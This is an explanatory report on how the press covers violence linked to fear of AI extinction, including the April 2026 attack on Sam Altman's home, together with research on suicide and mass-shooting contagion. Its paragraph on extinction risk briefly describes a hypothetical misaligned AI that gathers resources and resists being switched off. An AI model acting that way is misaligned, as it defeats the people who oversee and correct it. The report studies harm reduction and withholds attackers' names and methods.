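# Responsible reporting on violence motivated by fears of AI catastrophe

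## Which attacks have been linked to fear of AI, and what is known about them?

Responsible reporting on violence involves deciding what to publish after an attack, including whether to name the attacker or show their face, whether to print what they wrote, how to describe the motive, and whom to interview. Journalists and researchers had long worked on these choices for suicides, mass shootings and terrorism. The choices became relevant to artificial intelligence on 10 April 2026, when someone firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Soon afterwards, a man at OpenAI's headquarters threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas who, according to the authorities, had written that AI would cause human extinction. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges. In this report, "the April 2026 attack" means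 both the firebombing and the threats at the headquarters.

This section does not name any attacker or accused person. The American who mailed bombs to academics and others between 1978 and 1995 appears only as the Unabomber. The section also leaves out private addresses, methods, and quotations from anything an attacker wrote. This is a precaution, and readers lose very little by it. Whether naming attackers leads to more attacks is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

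### The April 2026 attack

The fullest account is the sworn statement that an FBI agent, Villalobos (2026), gave in *Criminal Complaint* to support the federal arrest warrant. Villalobos alleged that at about 3:37 a.m. the accused threw an incendiary device at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody reported an injury. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached the headquarters, struck its glass doors and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

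Officers also found a document on him. Villalobos describes it as a three-part text that attacks AI and the executives of AI companies, claims an attempt on Altman's life, discusses extinction, and lists names and addresses of executives and investors. The suspect appears to have emailed a similar version that day to people at his former college. The document is the main public evidence of motive and is unusually direct, but the public has only the prosecution's account of it. An affidavit of this kind only has to show probable cause, and Villalobos wrote that it left out facts not needed for that purpose.

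State prosecutors brought the heavier case, with eleven counts, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). Eight counts concern Altman's home, two for attempted murder and six for arson, attempted arson, and possessing or igniting the device. The three concerning the headquarters are for attempted criminal threats, possession of a flammable substance and attempted arson of an occupied building. Prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas armed, with a list of targets, intending to kill Altman and anyone else in the house. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the second attempted-murder count is for a security guard at the home and that the state charges carry from 19 years to life.

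The federal case has two counts. Attempted destruction of property by means of explosives carries a sentence of five to twenty years. Possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes incendiary devices under US law, carries a sentence of up to ten years.

Neither federal count is a terrorism charge, though the word appeared in news coverage from the first week. US attorney Craig Missakian said in the press release *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) that prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an aim to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press story reported his statement without that condition. The press release was also imprecise about the accused's legal position. Its opening sentence states that he threw the device, without "allegedly", and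 the reminder that he is presumed innocent comes near the end.

### What has happened in court

The defence contested the charges from the first hearing, on 14 April. Diamond Ward, the public defender, told reporters that the case was "a property crime at best" and that the accused had been in an acute mental health crisis (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). The judge postponed the arraignment for three weeks. On 5 May the accused pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026).

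Later in May, the two sides argued over bail at a hearing that Courthouse News covered in *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Ward asked the judge to release the accused or set bail at $10,000, describing him as a community college student with a pizzeria job and no criminal record, whose mental health had declined and who had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, responded that the accused had planned for weeks and that it was "frankly luck" that nobody died. Trevisan also complained that most of the doctor's report provided by the defence was blacked out. Judge Kenneth Wine acknowledged that the accused might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody as a danger to the public.

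On 8 July Ward said for the defence that the accused had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, a California procedure in which a judge pauses a prosecution so that the defendant can get treatment, and can dismiss the charges if the treatment succeeds. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now.

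The psychosis claim could affect the verdict as well as the sentence, because attempted murder in California requires an actual intent to kill, and a defendant may offer evidence of mental disorder to argue that he never formed one. The claim also makes the motive hard to summarise. Someone can be psychotic and still hold a belief that sane people hold, and that belief may shape what he does while he is ill. A trial might partly establish how much of the act came from the illness and how much from the belief. So far the public has the prosecution's document and the defence's diagnosis, and neither side has had to test its evidence before a jury.

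The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which the prosecution must show enough evidence to justify a trial. As of early December 2026, reports of that hearing or of any later step in the state case are hard to find, and there is no sign of a verdict or a plea deal. The accused has made a first appearance in the separate federal case, which Courthouse News covered in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

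It is unclear whether he acted alone. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that police were trying to identify a young woman who they thought might have helped him. She had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy, and it would be a mistake to write about a "group" based on it.

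### The fear itself

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI ends humanity or permanently disempowers it. The argument for taking it seriously goes roughly like this. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including building better AI. Nobody has a reliable way to ensure that such a system will pursue the aims its makers intend. A system with other aims would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, since shutdown would defeat almost any aim. If it were capable enough, people might fail to stop it. People could also use such systems to make weapons, especially engineered pathogens, that they could not have made alone.

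Prominent people in the AI industry share this concern. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Warnings have since become more specific. In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in a public post that accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. The post passed 100 million views, according to *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026).

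Many informed people think the fear of extinction from AI is mistaken, or even harmful. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Belief in extinction risk is contested, but Nobel laureates and company heads hold it, so reporters have no grounds to treat it as evidence of delusion in someone accused of a crime, or to treat the crime as evidence about whether the belief is true.

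Nearly everyone who fears an AI catastrophe rejects violence. The head of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has long warned about advanced AI, condemned the April 2026 attack the day it happened, the Associated Press reported. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, also condemned the violence. It said the accused had no role in the group but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. Condemnations from organisations are weak evidence of what every sympathiser privately thinks. Stronger evidence is that very few attacks are known, although thousands of people have taken the risk seriously, many of them publicly and for years.

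### Other cases, and how strong the link is

A case belongs with the April 2026 attack only if someone committed or seriously threatened violence and there is evidence that fear of extinction was the reason. Few other cases come close to meeting both conditions.

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a feared attack by a co-founder of Stop AI. This small activist group, founded in 2024, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Its members had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and some had been arrested and tried for it. According to one of the group's leaders, the co-founder punched him in a quarrel about the organisation. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared within days. Fearing that he might attack OpenAI, Stop AI contacted the police and the company. No attack came, and as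 of July 2026 he was still missing.

The man's beliefs clearly link the case to AI, since he had helped to found a group on exactly this issue, but it is a weak example of violence. The evidence for what he intended comes from former colleagues who had just fallen out with him, and he has had no chance to answer it. It is well documented that people who shared his cause saw a danger and reported it, so the case is at least as relevant to prevention as to extremism.

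The killings attributed to the so-called Zizians are less clearly linked to fear of AI than they first appear. Outsiders gave that name to a loose group that split from the rationalist community of the San Francisco Bay Area, a network of people interested in reasoning well, many of whom see AI risk as the central cause. Several members had cared a great deal about that risk, and in 2019 some protested against organisations that worked on it. Investigators and reporters have since connected people around the group with several deaths, including those of a couple in Pennsylvania at the turn of 2023, a landlord in Vallejo, California, in January 2025, and a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont three days later. Prosecutors have charged people over some of these deaths.

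None of the dead was an AI developer or executive. The landlord had been in a long and violent dispute with tenants who belonged to the group, the couple were the parents of a member, and the agent died in a shootout at a traffic stop. Fear of AI helps explain how the group's members met, but on the public evidence it does not explain why anyone died. A headline that calls the killings AI violence therefore misstates the motive.

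Other incidents involved AI but arose from other grievances. Someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor over a data centre, which houses the computers AI runs on. People oppose data centres for local reasons such as electricity bills, water, noise and land, and need not be worried about extinction to do so. In a Wall Street Journal investigation, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) describe a man who applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name and then, complaining of a theft, allegedly threatened the children of its employees.

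Ellis and colleagues also report that on 15 April 2026, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a senior executive was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. It is unclear from the police records the reporters saw whether this was a threat, a sincere warning or a symptom of illness, or what the man believed about extinction, if anything.

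Fear that AI will cause human extinction is a documented or alleged motive in only two cases, an attack whose facts no court has yet settled and a feared attack that never took place.

### Why coverage is disputed

Not reporting this violence would do harm. People who work at AI companies, and their families and neighbours, have an interest in knowing that someone may be trying to kill them. Lawmakers cannot weigh the danger if nobody reports it. Reporting also protects the accused. Ward's claims, first that prosecutors had overcharged the case and later that the accused was psychotic, reached the public because reporters were in the courthouse. People who share the fear of AI can only speak against violence in its name if they know about the violence.

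Others worry that attention may lead to another attack, and the allegations give this worry some support. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the document invited others to join the accused's movement, and he sent a copy to his old college on the day of the attack. If that is right, he wanted readers, and every outlet that published his words gave him more. Altman used publicity to try to prevent another attack. Hours after the firebombing, he posted a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping, he wrote, that it might "dissuade the next person". There is also disagreement about whose rhetoric is to blame. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that talk of AI as inevitable breeds desperation.

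The AI cases are not enough to determine which worry should weigh more. The incident in Anthropic's lobby came five days after the news, but that doesn't establish that the news prompted it. A frightened company is more likely to record a strange visitor, and the man said he had come to give a warning. Only one attack has been completed, so there is no series to search for a pattern. Evidence on whether news of one act leads to another has to come from kinds of violence with a longer record.

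## How could news of one act lead to another?

Researchers have studied this question longest for suicide, testing for half a century whether suicides rise after the press reports one. Health authorities now base their advice to journalists on the results. People who harm themselves differ from people who attack others, so this research cannot establish what happens after a political attack. It is still the best available evidence of how much a news report can influence later acts, and it gives some idea of which parts of a report have that effect.

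Contagion occurs when an act, or news of it, makes further acts more likely, while imitation is one person copying all or part of another's act. News could cause contagion without much imitation if a report prompted someone to commit an act that looked nothing like the original. Bilsen (2018) notes in *Suicide and Youth* that several researchers prefer to speak of imitation, because "contagion" makes people sound infected and unable to decide for themselves.

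### Reports of suicide

People suspected that accounts of suicide could lead to imitation long before researchers studied it. The hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) kills himself over a woman he cannot have. Contemporaries blamed the book for a run of suicides among young men, and several European countries banned it. Researchers now call a rise in suicides after a publicised one the Werther effect. The sociologist David Phillips provided the first statistical evidence of it in 1974. According to the World Health Organization's media handbook, *Preventing suicide* (2023), he found 33 months over two decades in which a suicide made the front page in the United States, and suicides rose significantly in 26 of them.

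More than a hundred studies followed, of very uneven quality. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled the 31 usable ones in a meta-analysis, which combines separate studies into one estimate. Its main estimates use only the 20 studies with the least risk of bias. In the period after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, typically 28 days, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the reports gave the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%).

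In a country with 1,000 suicides in an ordinary month, a 13% rise means about 130 more deaths. After the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, the United States had 1,841 more suicides than expected between August and December, a rise of about 10%, according to a study cited by the World Health Organization (WHO).

Reporting on suicide in general showed no such effect. Each additional article was followed by a change of 0.2%, which was not distinguishable from zero. That result comes from only five studies, which covered reports of every kind and mostly measured effects only over the next day or week. Still, it is evidence against the idea that any mention of a suicide is dangerous. The harm seems to depend on who died and how the press reported the death.

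The 13% estimate is uncertain for several reasons. The studies compare periods before and after a report, so they cannot prove that the report caused the difference. Results varied widely between studies, and the pattern of published findings suggested that some null results went unpublished. Three of the 14 celebrity studies concerned Williams, and keeping only the best of those three lowered the estimate to 10%. The studies also end within two months, too soon to tell whether some of the people who died would otherwise have died later in the year. Other causes are less likely to explain the rise in deaths by the reported method, since a recession or a bad winter would be unlikely to increase deaths specifically by the method the celebrity used.

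The meta-analysis counted suicides in whole populations, so it did not test whether people respond more to someone like themselves, but other studies have. *Copycat effects after media reports on suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2009) covered all 179 people whose suicides Austria's 13 largest newspapers had reported by name between 1996 and 2006. In the 28 days after each report, the evidence of copying was strongest among people who matched the dead person in age group, sex and method. In South Korea, *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) likewise found a stronger response to celebrities of the reader's own sex.

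### Stories of people who lived

If people copy suicides they read about, they might also copy someone who gets through a suicidal crisis. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, using 497 articles that mentioned suicide in Austria's 11 largest newspapers in the first half of 2005. They coded each article for dozens of features. Then, in the region where the paper sold well, they compared the suicide rate in the week after publication with the rate in a week shortly before it.

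A statistical analysis sorted the articles into four groups, one of which consisted mostly of stories about people who had considered suicide but found another way to cope. After these articles, the weekly suicide rate fell by an average of 0.08 per 100,000 people, while across all the articles it rose by 0.04. The researchers named this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who gives up the idea of killing himself when three boys remind him of an alternative. In this report, a protective story is an account of someone who faced the same despair or fear and did not resort to harm.

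The link was weak, with a correlation of only −0.11 between belonging to this group and the change in suicides, and the group held fewer than 50 articles. Several articles could appear in one region in the same week, so many of them shared the same outcome. The WHO handbook reports that later studies found small reductions in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people who had read such stories, and describes the evidence on suicidal behaviour as still emerging. Articles built around expert opinion often listed support services, yet they were followed by slight rises in suicide, perhaps because they tended to include alarming claims about worsening social problems.

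The same study bears on the dispute over attackers. It linked repeated coverage of the same death with later suicides, but found no detectable link for articles that named the dead person, printed a photograph or quoted a suicide note. The study tested more than 40 features, so chance alone would produce a couple of apparent links, and small groups (only 24 articles quoted a note) could easily hide a real one. The WHO handbook also describes a study of youth suicide clusters, by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, that points the other way. It found that newspaper stories about the first death tended to be more prominent and more detailed, giving the name, the method or the existence of a note. Even for suicide, then, the case against details of method and against repetition is better established than the case against names and faces.

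### The Vienna underground

The best-known example of journalists changing their coverage comes from Vienna. Suicides on the city's underground had climbed steeply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 a working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and discussed them with the press, which agreed not to report the cases. Suicides on the underground fell by 75% in the second half of that year and stayed down for five years, according to *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994).

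The sudden fall in Vienna may have been partly a return to normal after a steep climb, and there was no comparable city where the press carried on as before. However, later statistical work estimated that the guidelines reduced suicides across Austria by 81 a year, with an interval from 13 to 149, and found most of the reduction in the area where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. A national trend unrelated to the press would not have followed newspaper circulation. The fall in total suicides also suggests that people did not just turn to other methods. The Vienna evidence cannot show which omission was responsible, because the newspapers dropped the method, the place, the names and the repetition all at once.

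### The current advice on suicide

In its current advice, from 2023, the WHO asks journalists not to lead with a suicide or keep returning to it, and not to describe the method or identify the place. They should avoid sensational language and should not present suicide as a normal response or a solution to trouble. The WHO discourages pictures and footage of the scene, urges great caution with pictures of the person, and asks newsrooms not to publish details of a suicide note, even one that is already public. It also says reporters should never reduce a suicide to one cause, because there are always many.

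On the positive side, the handbook recommends stories about coping, caution in interviewing the bereaved, and information about where to get help. (In the United States and Canada people can call or text 988, and the International Association for Suicide Prevention lists services elsewhere.)

In an annex on mass killings, the WHO says there is less research on imitation of these killings than of suicide, though there is some evidence that sensational reports lead others to copy them. It points to recommendations that the media give the killers less attention. It also warns against explaining these attacks by the attacker's suicidal thoughts, because those thoughts are common in any population and the attacks are extremely rare.

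Applying this advice to political violence requires an explanation of how news influences the person who goes on to act. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, each of which depends on a different part of a news story. Leaving out a name, for example, would block some of them but not others.

### Learning that the act is possible

A person may never have thought of an act until they hear that someone else has done it. If the prosecutors are right about the April 2026 attack, everyone who followed the news now knows that fear of extinction can lead someone to try to kill the head of an AI company.

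The suicide research offers only partial guidance here. The WHO warns that an unusual method can spread quickly after sensational coverage, but the 2020 meta-analysis excluded studies of newly emerging methods. According to social learning theories, which go back to the psychologist Albert Bandura, an observer has to notice an act, remember it, be able to reproduce it, and have a reason to do so. Seeing the consequences for the person who committed the act affects the observer's motivation. These theories describe how somebody could pick up an act from the news, but they do not explain why almost none of the millions who see the same coverage repeat it.

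Readers learn this lesson from the bare fact that the attack took place, which newspapers cannot withhold. Vienna's papers could stay silent about deaths on the underground because few people outside the families needed to know. Nobody could have kept a fire at the home of one of the world's best-known executives quiet, and silence from the press would have let rumours spread.

Reporters can influence how easy an attack looks. Meindl, Ivy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* that would-be killers learn from the media that a shooting takes little money, skill or practice. Readers can learn something similar from a story that describes how close an attacker got or which guard was looking the other way. Editors can cut those details, and the public would lose almost nothing. They can also give enough space to what followed, which in the April 2026 case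 was a quick arrest and a possible life sentence. Whether reporting these consequences deters anyone is untested, but they are true and newsworthy.

### Copying its form

The suicide research most strongly supports imitation of form, because it found a 30% rise in deaths by the reported method. Ray Surette, an American criminologist who has studied copycat crime for decades, thinks form is most of what criminals take from the media.

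Surette compares news and films to a rudder rather than a trigger. They seldom create a wish to commit a crime, and more often steer someone who already has the wish towards a particular technique, target or time. His evidence includes accounts from prisoners, a minority of whom say they tried a crime they had seen depicted, usually borrowing the technique. Surette also concludes that copying is more common in theft and other crimes committed for gain, where instructions are useful, than in violence that expresses a feeling, where people lack a motive more often than a method.

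After celebrity suicides, the total number of suicides rises, not only the share by one method, so at least for suicide the news seems to do more than influence the choice of method. That may not contradict Surette, since those who died may already have been close to the act. *Forensic psychiatry in the age of the internet*, a case report, describes an adolescent who used online forums to plan a mass shooting and raises the possibility that the forums also gave him the idea. One case cannot show how often this happens, and an enthusiastic forum is quite different from a newspaper.

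On Surette's view, the details that matter most for reporters are practical ones, such as the weapon, how the attacker made or got it, the route, the timing and the address. Leaving these out would not remove anyone's grievance, but it might make the next attack clumsier or less deadly. The choice of target is another such detail. A newspaper that printed the names in the document police found after the April 2026 attack would be suggesting targets to readers already looking for one. Omitting these details has limited benefit because determined people can find much of this information elsewhere, but the public loses almost nothing by it.

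Surette's distinction also makes influence harder to prove than it looks. Suppose one man attacks an executive's house, and a month later another man, who closely followed news of the attack, does the same thing in the same way. The second man may have copied the first, or he may have been obsessed with the executive for a year and followed the news because of that obsession.

Mohiyeddini (2026) argues in *When severe violence becomes a script* that resemblance alone is weak evidence that news of one act influenced another. A person's earlier state of mind affects which stories they seek out, so they may read about an act and then commit a similar one even if the story changed nothing. Mohiyeddini proposes a stricter test, in which investigators would compare the person's searches, messages and plans from before and after the story appeared. Influence becomes likely if a rare detail of the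 publicised act is missing from the earlier material, appears in the later material, and then features in the crime. It also becomes likely if the person already had a plan and began rehearsing it or searching for related information much more intensively once the story was out. Investigators would also compare the crime with other well-known cases from the same period. If it resembles those just as closely, its likeness to the publicised act means little.

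The paper's main example is a Texas trial. In 2002 a jury convicted a mother with a long history of psychotic illness of killing her children. The prosecution's only mental health expert had testified that a television drama had recently shown a mother who committed the same crime and was acquitted as insane, and the prosecutor suggested that the defendant had taken the idea from the programme. The episode did not exist, but nobody checked before the claim helped convict her. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 2005, and a second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity.

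Mohiyeddini designed the model for killings of children by mothers with psychosis, and nobody has tested it even on those cases. It requires a way to score how closely two crimes resemble each other, which does not yet exist. Applying it to people with a political grievance would also require a new definition of who is vulnerable. The central point about resemblance does not depend on solving these problems. To call the incident in Anthropic's lobby an imitation, a reporter would need to know what the man was writing and searching for before 10 April, and whether that changed afterwards.

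Such a strict test suits a claim about a particular person, but an editor deciding that evening whether to describe a weapon has to act on the risk before any proof is possible. A precaution with little downside can make sense on much weaker evidence.

### Wanting the same attention

Some attackers want to be known, and for them news coverage is part of the reward. James Meindl and Jonathan Ivy, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper on mass shootings, argued in 2017 that the media encourage what psychologists call generalised imitation. This is the learned ability to reproduce acts one has only seen or heard described, often long afterwards and in altered form. Children learn to imitate by being rewarded for it, and from then on they can copy acts they have never been rewarded for copying. People imitate more readily when the person they observe resembles them, has high status or gets something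 desirable out of the act, and heavy coverage can present a killer in all three ways.

The later paper, by Meindl and colleagues, focuses on fame-seeking attackers, people who attack partly to get public attention. Citing earlier research, they report that fame-seeking mass shooters were 20.4 years old on average, compared with 34.5 for other mass shooters, and killed an average of 7.2 people per attack, compared with 3.0. Such a person learns from the news that a massacre almost always brings immediate fame, that more deaths bring more fame, and that a written statement may add to it. Most other ways of seeking fame are slow and usually fail, so this one can attract someone who is lonely and feels the world owes them recognition.

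This account is theoretical. The researchers cannot run experiments on mass shootings, and they infer the wish for fame from what the killers said, wrote and posted. They do not claim that the account fits every mass shooter, or even every fame-seeking one.

News reports make attackers famous by publishing their names, faces and life stories and comparing them with earlier killers. Campaigns to omit attackers' names aim to remove that reward while still informing the public about the event. However, the omission could only affect people who want personal fame. Someone who attacks to spread a warning may not care whether anyone learns their name, and would gain far more from seeing the warning in print. The allegations about the April 2026 attack fit this motive at least as well as a desire for fame.

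### Identifying with the attacker

Readers may also imitate someone they identify with. The 2020 meta-analysis offers this as one explanation for the rise in suicides after a celebrity's suicide, and it fits the Austrian and South Korean findings about age and sex. Bilsen's review adds that young people are more inclined to imitate someone who shares their mood or circumstances, or whom they admire.

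People may be less likely to imitate those they don't admire. The Austrian study of named suicides found that a rise in similar deaths was less likely when newspapers had described the dead person as a suspected or convicted criminal. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a literature review, concludes that imitation follows the deaths of entertainers and politicians but not those of famous villains. If the same held for violence, most people's revulsion at an attacker would offer some protection. But a few people may see a political attacker as a hero, and they include those most likely to act.

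Whether readers identify with an attacker depends on the biography and photographs in the coverage and, above all, on how it explains the motive. The WHO advises against attributing a suicide to a single cause, partly because vulnerable readers who have had the same experience are more likely to identify with the person who died. If a headline says that a man attacked an AI executive because he feared extinction, everyone who shares that fear has something in common with him. Most of them would recognise much less of themselves in a fuller account that included the defence's claim of acute psychosis and the months of worsening health before the attack. But a long, sympathetic profile of a gentle, clever young man who could no longer bear what he believed was coming may be accurate and still make him easier to identify with.

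Protective stories could also help here. The coping articles in Austria are thought to have worked because readers could identify with somebody who went on living. An equivalent here would be a story about someone who despaired over extinction risk, perhaps had violent thoughts, and then got treatment, joined a lawful campaign or learned to live with the uncertainty. Nobody has tested whether such stories reduce political violence. The WHO advises featuring several ordinary people rather than one heroic figure, because a heroic recovery can seem out of reach to a reader in crisis. That advice would be easy to follow, as many people have had similar experiences.

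### Seeing the public excuse it

The last proposed route is approval. According to Bilsen, young people are more likely to imitate a suicide when people around them treat it as understandable or brave. The meta-analysis suggests a related process, normalisation, in which frequent reports make suicide seem an acceptable way to deal with difficulties.

The clearest recent example of public approval for a political killing came after a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in New York on 4 December 2024. Within hours people were joking about the death online, and many treated the killer as an avenger of patients whose insurers had refused to pay for their care. On 14 August 2026 a 28-year-old man pleaded guilty to federal charges over the killing (Scannell, Brown and del Valle, CNN, 2026). He still faced a state murder trial.

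Polls showed less support for the killing than social media did. In an Emerson College poll of 1,000 registered voters about a week after the killing, 68% called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17% called them acceptable. Among voters under 30, 41% called them acceptable and 40% unacceptable, though this group was small enough that the true figures could differ by several points either way. In another December 2024 poll, by NORC at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said the killer bore at least moderate responsibility for the death. About seven in ten said the same of insurers' coverage denials or profits.

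Calling a killing acceptable in a survey is very different from being willing to commit one, and the second poll shows that people can blame an industry without excusing a murder. No poll can show whether approval of this killing made a later attack more likely. But the approval did change what a potential attacker can expect, because anyone now thinking of shooting an unpopular executive has seen strangers cheer for someone who did.

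Newsrooms spread approval of the killing when they quote jubilant posts, show the merchandise, or repeat a flattering nickname in a headline. Such posts are easy to find and are weak evidence of how many people agree, so cutting them would often make a story more accurate. Leaving out the approval altogether would be a mistake, because it was an important fact about American opinion that politicians and insurers needed to know. Citing a poll would put it in proportion by also showing that a large majority condemned the killing. The same standard would suit reporting on AI, where a few posts celebrating an attack on an executive could easily be presented as public opinion.

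### Where the comparison with suicide breaks down

Suicide and political attack differ in motive. A person who dies by suicide usually wants to escape pain, and news of another death can make escape seem nearer. An attacker wants to punish other people, stop them or frighten them into changing course. To copy an attack, a reader has to share some of that purpose, or have another that the attack would serve, and has to overcome a much stronger moral objection. This should make imitation rarer. But because attackers want to affect other people, news of an attack's results could matter in a way it does not for suicide. If an attack appeared to change a company's policy, others might conclude that attacks work. Companies and governments therefore have a reason not to link a concession to an attack, and reporters have a reason to check any claim that an attack caused one.

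The second difference is the number of people a report might influence. The meta-analysis cites a survey in which 9.4 million American adults, about 4% of the total, had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. A harmful report can therefore reach many people at risk, and suicides are common enough for a 13% rise to show up in national statistics. Very few people are close to attacking an AI executive. Even if such attacks happened once a month on average, far more often than anything on record, and each one raised the rate by 13% for the following month, a researcher would need roughly a thousand months with a recent attack and another thousand without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An effect as large as the one for celebrity suicides could therefore exist and go undetected for generations. For the same reason, researchers could not show that there is no effect.

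The public also has a claim to know an attacker's reasons, which it seldom has after a suicide. The WHO can tell journalists to leave out the details of a suicide note because they mostly concern the dead person and the family. The reasons for the April 2026 attack bear on both the charges and the verdict. AI companies need to know them to protect their staff, and campaigners need to know them to recognise a member who is in trouble. A surviving attacker also goes on trial, and each hearing puts the case back in the news. Repeated coverage is among the features of reporting most consistently linked to further suicides, but open courts depend on reporters continuing to cover a case.

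## Does media coverage cause more attacks?

American mass shootings are the best available test of whether media coverage causes more attacks. They happen often enough to study statistically, the worst become national news within hours, and researchers have looked for contagion among them since 2015. Few have a political aim, so they are only a partial guide to what news of a political attack might do.

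In 2019 a gunman killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, and a day later another killed nine in Dayton, Ohio. The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, reported no apparent link between the two. Pairs like this have still persuaded many people that one shooting leads to another and that the news is to blame, but those are separate claims. Shootings could cluster, meaning they happen closer together in time than chance predicts, for reasons unrelated to the news. News could also influence shootings too slowly to produce clusters.

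### Do mass shootings cluster?

Most claims about contagion among mass shooters go back to *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015). The researchers fitted a model in which one killing temporarily makes another more likely. They used the dates of 176 American mass killings with firearms between 2006 and 2013, each with at least four people dead besides the killer.

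The model starts with a baseline, the number of killings to expect on a given day if none influenced any other. The researchers calculated it from a running average of the data, so it changes over the years, and adjusted it for season or day of the week where those mattered. Each killing then adds a little to the expected number for the following days. The addition is largest the next day and shrinks by a fixed proportion each day after that. The researchers found the size and duration of the addition that best fit the real dates, then checked whether the fit was clearly better than with no addition.

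The branching ratio is the average number of new attacks that one attack directly sets off, calculated by summing the added risk over all the following days. For the firearm killings, the best fit was a ratio of 0.30 with an average delay of about 13 days. Killings of this kind happened about once every 17 days. On these figures, the daily chance of an extra killing is roughly one in 45 the day after a killing and about one in 120 two weeks after it.

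The 13 days is an average delay, so the danger does not end after 13 days, as people often assume. More than a third of the killings that the model attributes to contagion come later than that. Both estimates are also uncertain. Towers and colleagues wrote that each killing incites "at least" 0.30 new ones, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.56, and the interval for the delay runs from 4 to 47 days.

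For school shootings the ratio was 0.22. For shootings that hit at least three people but killed no more than three, the researchers found no significant contagion, and suggested that such events are too common to be sensational. The data don't fully support that explanation, because the estimate for these shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for the mass killings, but with a wider interval that reached down to zero.

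Towers and colleagues did not measure news coverage. They started from the idea that media attention spreads the killings, but they state that they tested whether the dates showed contagion "by whatever means". They found that killings close together in time were no closer together on the map. National news coverage would produce that pattern, but so would any other national influence. The paper does not report that mass media coverage was a significant driver of contagion, or that social media was a larger one, though Tony Biasotti attributed both findings to it in *Reporters shouldn't profile mass shooters, say experts* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2018).

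Some researchers doubt that mass killings cluster more than chance would predict. Lankford and Tomek (2018), in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, re-examined the same years and ran 500 simulations that assigned the killings to random dates. The real killings did not cluster in a way that pointed to short-term contagion. Killings that had attracted more public attention showed no sign of contagion either.

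Random dates bunch together far more than people expect. There were 232 mass killings of all kinds in those eight years, so about two thirds of them would be followed by another within two weeks by chance alone. *Could Mass Killings Be Contagious?* (Macmillan Learning, 2016) describes how Londoners in the Second World War made the same mistake, seeing a pattern in where German bombs fell when a later analysis showed that the spread was random.

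Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson also disagreed with Towers. They found that mass killings happened at a steady rate for more than a decade and that some types seemed to occur at random, according to the University of Illinois' *Mass killings happen randomly, yet rate has remained steady, study finds* (2017). Towers and two of her co-authors answered the critics in 2018. They argued that the other teams had lost information about when each killing happened by grouping the killings into blocks of time. They also tested the original model on several years of new data and found that it predicted the pattern well. Using a different method, Hornberger, King and Jacobson found no prominent contagion but some evidence of a subtle one in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (2025).

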